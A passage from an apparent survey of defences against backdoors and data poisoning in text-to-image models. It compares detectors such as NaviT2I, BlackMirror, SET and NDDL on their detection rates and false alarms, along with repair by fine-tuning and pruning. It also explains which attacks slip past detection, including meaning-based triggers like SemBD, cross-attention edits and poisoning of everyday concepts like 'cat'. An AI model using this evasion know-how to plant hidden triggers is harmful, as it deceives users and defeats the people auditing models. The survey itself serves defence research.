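Triggers based on the meaning of a whole sentence are harder to stop this way. Chen and colleagues designed SemBD so that a defender couldn't find the trigger by trying out strings, and a faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning that activates it. Their mathematical bound suggests that the effect weakens as a prompt's embedding moves away from the trigger sentences, so a distant enough description might not activate the attack. But the attack still worked when emojis replaced words, so the description might have to be very distant.

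For poisoned everyday concepts, these defences are at best a stopgap. An operator can block the concept and related concepts while replacing or repairing the model, but this means refusing many ordinary requests.

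## Can poisoning be found without knowing the trigger's wording?

A defender can often find a backdoor without knowing its trigger, by checking how the model behaves instead of which words the user typed. In their developers' own tests, the best detectors from 2025 and 2026 catch at least nine in ten prompts whose trigger is an added character, word or phrase. But the three detectors that Chen and colleagues tried mostly missed the SemBD attack. No published test appears to cover poison attached to an everyday concept such as "cat".

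### What each detector assumes about a trigger

None of these detectors needs a list of suspicious words, but each relies on an assumption about what a trigger does to the model.

UFID adds random phrases to the user's prompt, generates several pictures and flags the prompt if the pictures are too alike. This relies on the trigger determining the whole picture. It suits VillanDiffusion, whose trigger returns the same picture whatever else the prompt contains, but not EvilEdit, where a request for a beautiful cat walking among people still produces people, with a zebra in place of the cat.

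T2IShield also checks whether a trigger dominates the prompt, using the model's attention maps. Each word in a prompt has a map that records how strongly it influences each region of the picture. These maps normally differ from word to word, but they become nearly identical when a trigger dominates, and T2IShield then flags the prompt. One version (FTT) measures the overall structure of the maps, and another (CDA) compares them in finer detail. *Fine-grained Prompt Screening* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) found near-identical maps with Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, but not with EvilEdit or the personalization attack by Huang and colleagues.

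NaviT2I makes a weaker assumption, that a few tokens change the model's activity out of proportion to their meaning. Zhai, Li and colleagues, in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* (2025), designed it to blank out one content word at a time and compute, for each word k,

V_k = (change in the image generator's activations) / (change in the text embedding)

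The division accounts for words that change the activations a lot simply because they matter to the meaning. NaviT2I flags a prompt if its highest V stands out from the rest by more than is usual for clean prompts. It checks only the first denoising step, because the early steps largely determine what the picture will show. When Zhai and colleagues switched prompts partway through generation, the picture matched the first prompt, even if the second had guided more of the steps. A typical check takes about seven denoising steps, while UFID needs 200.

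GrainPS, the detector by Xu and colleagues, tests whether a word changes the meaning of an object more than it should. In a clean model, "beautiful cat" and "cat" have similar keys and values in the cross-attention layers. In the EvilEdit model, adding "beautiful" moves them far apart. Some innocent words do this too, since a motorcycle store is quite different from a store in general. GrainPS therefore subtracts the similarity that BERT, a separate language model, finds between the same two texts:

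score(w, o) = sim_image model(w + o, o) − sim_BERT(w + o, o)

Here o is an object word and w is another word in the prompt. A very low score means w changes o much more inside the image model than in ordinary language.

The table shows the share of triggered prompts that three detectors caught on Stable Diffusion 1.4, averaged over six backdoored models for each attack.

| Attack | UFID | T2IShield | GrainPS |
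|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 83.4% | 95.0% | 94.5% |
| VillanDiffusion | 100% | 85.3% | 92.0% |
| Personalization | 7.1% | 14.7% | 86.9% |
| EvilEdit | 3.2% | 33.0% | 90.6% |

UFID and T2IShield assume that a trigger overrides the rest of the prompt, so they fail on attacks that change only one object and let the rest of the picture vary with the prompt.

Zhai and colleagues report that NaviT2I also works on a wider range of attacks, with an average AUROC of 96.3% over eight backdoors. (AUROC is the chance that the detector rates a random triggered prompt as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 50%.) The score was lower for EvilEdit (85.5%) and for a trigger that was a whole sentence, "I like this photo." (89.7%). A sentence spreads the trigger over several tokens, which fits the detector's assumption less well.

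Scores from different papers are hard to compare. NaviT2I's AUROC against EvilEdit was 85.5% in the original paper, but 70.8% and 95.5% in later papers. The prompts differ between papers, and Zhai and colleagues kept only EvilEdit prompts on which the attack had worked. Comparisons within one paper are safer, though researchers have an interest in their own detector doing well.

### Would they notice a poisoned "cat"?

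The closest published test used the VillanDiffusion attack with "kitty" as the trigger, which NaviT2I detected with an AUROC of 98.9% and UFID with 95.7%. Zhai and colleagues inserted this everyday word into captions from a general collection, and the attack made the model return one fixed picture, whereas in Wu and colleagues' attack the user asks for a cat.

GrainPS would probably miss that attack, because it uses the object word as its reference. If "cat" already produces the caricature, then "fluffy cat" and "cat" match, and there is no mismatch to detect. The difficulty for NaviT2I is that blanking out "cat" in "a photo of a cat" removes the subject of the picture, which should change the activations a great deal even in a clean model. The prompt also has only one other content word to compare "cat" with.

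UFID might catch the caricature if it fills the picture and looks much the same each time. It would be less likely to catch Nightshade, which makes prompts for dogs produce cats, because those cats can vary as much as ordinary ones. These predictions are based on how the detectors work, and nobody seems to have tested them.

### How BlackMirror uses stability across wordings

BlackMirror, which Li and colleagues presented in March 2026, compares the picture with the request and then checks whether any mismatch survives a change of prompt. It needs no access to the model's internals. Suppose a user types "A cute dog jumps up to catch a frisbee", and the backdoored model draws a cat catching a frisbee on some grass. The check would go roughly as follows:

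1. A language model lists the objects in the prompt: a dog and a frisbee.
2. A model that can describe images lists the objects in the picture. It does this several times, and BlackMirror keeps the objects that appear in at least half of the lists: a cat, a frisbee and grass.
3. BlackMirror compares the two lists. The frisbee is in both, so it counts as safe. The cat and the grass are new, and the dog is missing.
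4. It removes safe objects from the prompt at random, which might leave "A cute dog jumps up", and generates five new pictures.
5. For each suspicious object, it asks the image-describing model whether the object is in each new picture. The stability score of a new object o is the average probability of a "yes":

s(o) = (1/N) Σᵢ P(o is in picture i)

For a missing object, the score is the average probability of a "no".

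6. If the highest score exceeds a threshold, BlackMirror flags the prompt.

The grass may disappear once the frisbee does, but the cat should stay. BlackMirror runs similar checks for inserted patches and added styles.

Transfer across wordings therefore helps the defender by making an effect easier for BlackMirror to confirm, although it also makes the effect harder to block with a list. If an effect appeared only with one exact sentence, it would disappear in step 4, and BlackMirror would classify it as an accident.

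The table gives the results on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with UFID's false alarms for comparison.

| Effect | Attack | Triggered prompts caught | Clean prompts flagged | Clean prompts flagged by UFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped object | BadT2I | 90% | 14% | 52% |
| | EvilEdit | 86% | 10% | 38% |
| | Personalization | 96% | 0% | 52% |
| | Rickrolling | 100% | 4% | 60% |
| Fixed image | VillanDiffusion | 100% | 28% | 0% |
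| Inserted patch | BadT2I | 96% | 16% | 60% |
| Added style | Rickrolling | 100% | 20% | 68% |
| | BadT2I | 96% | 28% | 60% |

(BadT2I is an attack that poisons the training pairs.)

On average, BlackMirror caught 95% of triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 15% of clean ones. Without checking whether a mismatch between prompt and image persisted across prompts, it wrongly flagged 93% of clean ones. The detector relies mainly on this check because image models often add or omit something, which makes a single mismatch very weak evidence of poisoning.

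The individual rates are rough. They are all consistent with a test of about 50 prompts per attack (28.12%, for example, is 9 out of 32), although the paper describes generating 200. With a test that small, one more false alarm would change a rate by three or four percentage points. The paper's text also gives false alarm rates below 5% for BadT2I and EvilEdit, but its table lists 14% and 10%.

A false-alarm rate of 15% would be a serious problem in a live service. Half of the test prompts were meant to contain triggers. If only one prompt in 1,000 contained one, BlackMirror would raise almost 160 false alarms for every triggered prompt it caught. It may be more useful for inspecting a model before release, because innocent mismatches should involve many different objects, while a backdoor should keep producing the same one.

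BlackMirror seems better suited than GrainPS to detecting an attack that poisons the word "cat". If a prompt for a cat on a sofa produced a caricature of a man on a sofa, the cat would be missing and the man would be unrequested, and both mismatches should persist when the sofa is removed from the prompt. This check doesn't depend on whether the trigger is an added character or the word "cat" itself. But BlackMirror would miss an attack that makes a model draw Pepe the Frog for "cartoon frog", because Pepe is a cartoon frog, which fits the request.

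### SemBD looks almost like a clean model

A low detection rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same detector flags a clean model. Chen and colleagues report both rates for SemBD, the backdoor triggered by a whole scene described in almost any wording. The table shows how often each detector raised an alarm on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with VillanDiffusion for comparison.

| Detector | Clean model | SemBD | VillanDiffusion |
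|---|---|---|---|
| NaviT2I | 9.8% | 12.0% | 99.0% |
| UFID | 18.7% | 20.1% | 85.8% |
| T2IShield (FTT) | 11.4% | 25.8% | 96.7% |
| T2IShield (CDA) | 5.4% | 2.0% | 68.5% |

NaviT2I and UFID flagged SemBD's trigger prompts barely more often than they flagged prompts on a clean model. The FTT version of T2IShield responded to the backdoor but missed about three-quarters of the trigger prompts. The CDA version flagged fewer prompts than it did on the clean model.

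Chen and colleagues attribute SemBD's evasion of detection partly to its lack of a fixed trigger. NaviT2I looks for individual tokens with an outsized effect, but SemBD doesn't depend on any single token. However, T2IShield caught a simpler version of SemBD 98% to 100% of the time, so independence from wording doesn't by itself explain the evasion.

EvilEdit is another reason to doubt that wording alone explains the missed detections. Its trigger is a fixed phrase, yet in the same test NaviT2I flagged only 22.2% of its prompts, and the CDA version of T2IShield flagged only 10.8%. Both attacks edit the cross-attention layers directly, which may leave fewer of the signs these tools detect.

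BlackMirror might do better against SemBD, because almost everything in the image can be wrong, as when a user asks for a cat chasing a butterfly and gets an astronaut on a horse. Neither paper reports testing BlackMirror on SemBD. BlackMirror deletes parts of the prompt, which could be a weakness because deleting part of SemBD's scene usually switches the backdoor off. However, it deletes only objects that the model drew correctly, and in this example there would be none.

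### Two detectors from 2026 that learn what normal looks like

Newer detectors rely less on a particular sign of an attack. They measure how the model behaves on clean prompts and flag behavior that differs.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, present a detector called SET, released in April. (BlackMirror's authors are a different team, despite the shared surname.) SET multiplies the cross-attention scores S by a factor λ and records how much the layer's output changes:

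R(λ) = softmax(λS) · V

A factor above 1 concentrates attention on the best-matching tokens, and a factor below 1 spreads it out. SET repeats this with several factors, learns the usual pattern of changes from 1,000 clean prompts, and flags prompts whose changes don't fit that pattern.

An example with two tokens shows what the measurement picks up. Let the tokens have scores a and b, values v₁ and v₂, and attention weights p₁ and p₂. The output is p₁v₁ + p₂v₂, and its rate of change at λ = 1 is

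p₁p₂(a − b)(v₁ − v₂)

The output therefore reacts most when two tokens with different scores and different values share the attention. A backdoor that alters the scores or the values usually alters this reaction too. The paper proves that a small change in λ separates clean and triggered prompts if their average reactions differ in size, but it doesn't prove that every backdoor creates such a difference.

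Across five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, SET had an average AUROC of 95.1%, against 86.0% for the best older method. The most relevant attack is Zhang and colleagues' backdoor, whose trigger is a sentence structure. SET's AUROC on that attack was 92.9%, while NaviT2I's was 54.9%, close to guessing. Although SET ranked the prompts well, its cutoff between clean and suspicious was in the wrong place, so its accuracy was only 64.9% on that attack and 65.1% on EvilEdit, compared with 50% for guessing.

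SET is also sensitive to its settings. When Li and colleagues used 600 clean prompts instead of 1,000, the average AUROC fell to 37.8%, and with 1,200 it was 44.5%. Both are worse than guessing. Swings this large suggest that the chosen settings fit these five attacks, and a defender facing an unknown attack would have no examples for adjusting them.

NDDL, a detector from a third team (Li and colleagues, September 2026), summarises the attention, the half-finished image and the predicted noise as a list of numbers at each denoising step. A small network trained only on clean prompts predicts each list from the previous one. NDDL flags the prompt if the actual lists differ too much from the predictions over a few consecutive steps.

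We can derive when this should work. Let F be the true rule that maps the list r at one step to the list at the next step in normal generation, and suppose the network's prediction is never off by more than η.

1. For a clean prompt, the next list is F(r), so the prediction error is at most η.
2. For a triggered prompt, the next list is F(r) + δ, where δ is the push from the backdoor. The network's own error can cancel at most η of that push, so the prediction error is at least ‖δ‖ − η.
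3. The two cases can't overlap if ‖δ‖ − η > η, which means ‖δ‖ > 2η.

A backdoor is certain to be visible in a step if it shifts generation by more than twice the network's largest error. A smaller shift may or may not be visible.

NDDL's reported accuracy ranged from 96.8% to 99.0% over five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and was above 97% for all five on SDXL. It was 91.2% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 92.3% on PixArt-α, two models with a newer design. The closest competitor was the detector from *STEDiff*, which looks for traces of the backdoor in the weights and across time steps. It was slightly more accurate than NDDL on the BadT2I attack, at 99.3%, but reached only 89.3% on the attack that *STEDiff* introduced.

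NDDL's word-replacement search for triggers, described earlier, identified every token of the trigger in 98.8% of prompts with a one-token trigger and 89.2% of prompts with a sentence-long trigger.

All of NDDL's test triggers were fixed strings, such as an invisible character, "cool car" or "I like this photo." The tests show that a defender doesn't need to know the words in advance, but they don't show that NDDL works when a trigger has no fixed words. SET's test on sentence structure comes closer to that case. There are no published results for either detector on a trigger based on overall meaning or on a poisoned everyday concept.

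Both detectors could struggle with an everyday concept, because the "clean" prompts they learn from may include it. But a concept as common as "dog" in the dataset that Shan and colleagues examined would appear in about one prompt in 1,000, which is probably too few to change what the detectors learn. A more serious possibility is that a model trained to draw a caricature for "cat" does so in much the same way as it draws everything else, in which case there might be little unusual activity to detect and only the finished picture would be wrong.

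### Repairing the model without finding the trigger

A defender could try to remove the poisoning without detecting it first. The simplest way is to fine-tune the model further on clean pictures, but this has worked poorly so far. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a SemBD model on clean captioned pictures, and the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time, whether they updated all the weights or only a small added set.

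Wu and colleagues report a similar result for their poisoned models. After fine-tuning on unrelated data, the models still produced pictures over 75% similar to the meme. This suggests the poison largely survived, but a baseline is again missing, which matters because supposedly harmless pictures of dogs scored about 71% in another of their tests.

Unrelated data may be ineffective for repairing a poisoned model, as the cartoon automobiles were in the original attack. Correctly captioned pictures of cats would probably best repair a poisoned "cat". But a defender who doesn't know which concept was poisoned would need clean pictures of everything an attacker might have chosen, which is close to retraining the model.

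Pruning, which removes a share of the model's weights, did stop SemBD, but at a high cost in picture quality.

| Share of weights removed | Attack success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 23.8 |
| 30% | 97% | 27.3 |
| 40% | 63% | 29.5 |
| 50% | 0% | 47.5 |
| 70% | 0% | 35.5 |

Of the settings that fully removed the backdoor, even the best one, 70%, raised the FID by almost half. The match between prompts and pictures also got worse, with the average CLIP score falling from 25.3 to 20.6. A service could get better pictures by switching to another model.

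### Checking only the picture

A classifier that takes only the generated image as input does not depend on the prompt's wording. If it recognises the caricature after "a photo of a cat", it should recognise it just as well after "a picture of a cat" or a request in German.

Deciding what counts as a bad picture is difficult. Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker treats Pepe the Frog as safe, according to Wu and colleagues. They also cite a classifier that is more than 90% accurate at detecting unsafe images across five categories, including sexual, violent and hateful pictures, but 44.19% accurate on hateful memes. Many of these memes look like harmless cartoons to anyone who doesn't know their history.

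No classifier of this kind would catch Nightshade, because a picture of a cat is wrong only if the user asked for a dog. The simplest remedy is to measure how well the picture matches the prompt. Li and colleagues did this with CLIP as a baseline for BlackMirror, and the baseline caught 72% of triggered prompts but also flagged 42.5% of clean ones. A single overall score can easily miss one wrong object in an otherwise faithful picture, so BlackMirror compares the objects one by one.

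A service that already knows the meme could compare every picture with it directly, but would have to choose a similarity cutoff. A 90% cutoff would miss many of Wu and colleagues' poisoned cat pictures, which averaged about 81% similarity to the meme, while a cutoff near 70% might also block ordinary pictures of dogs.
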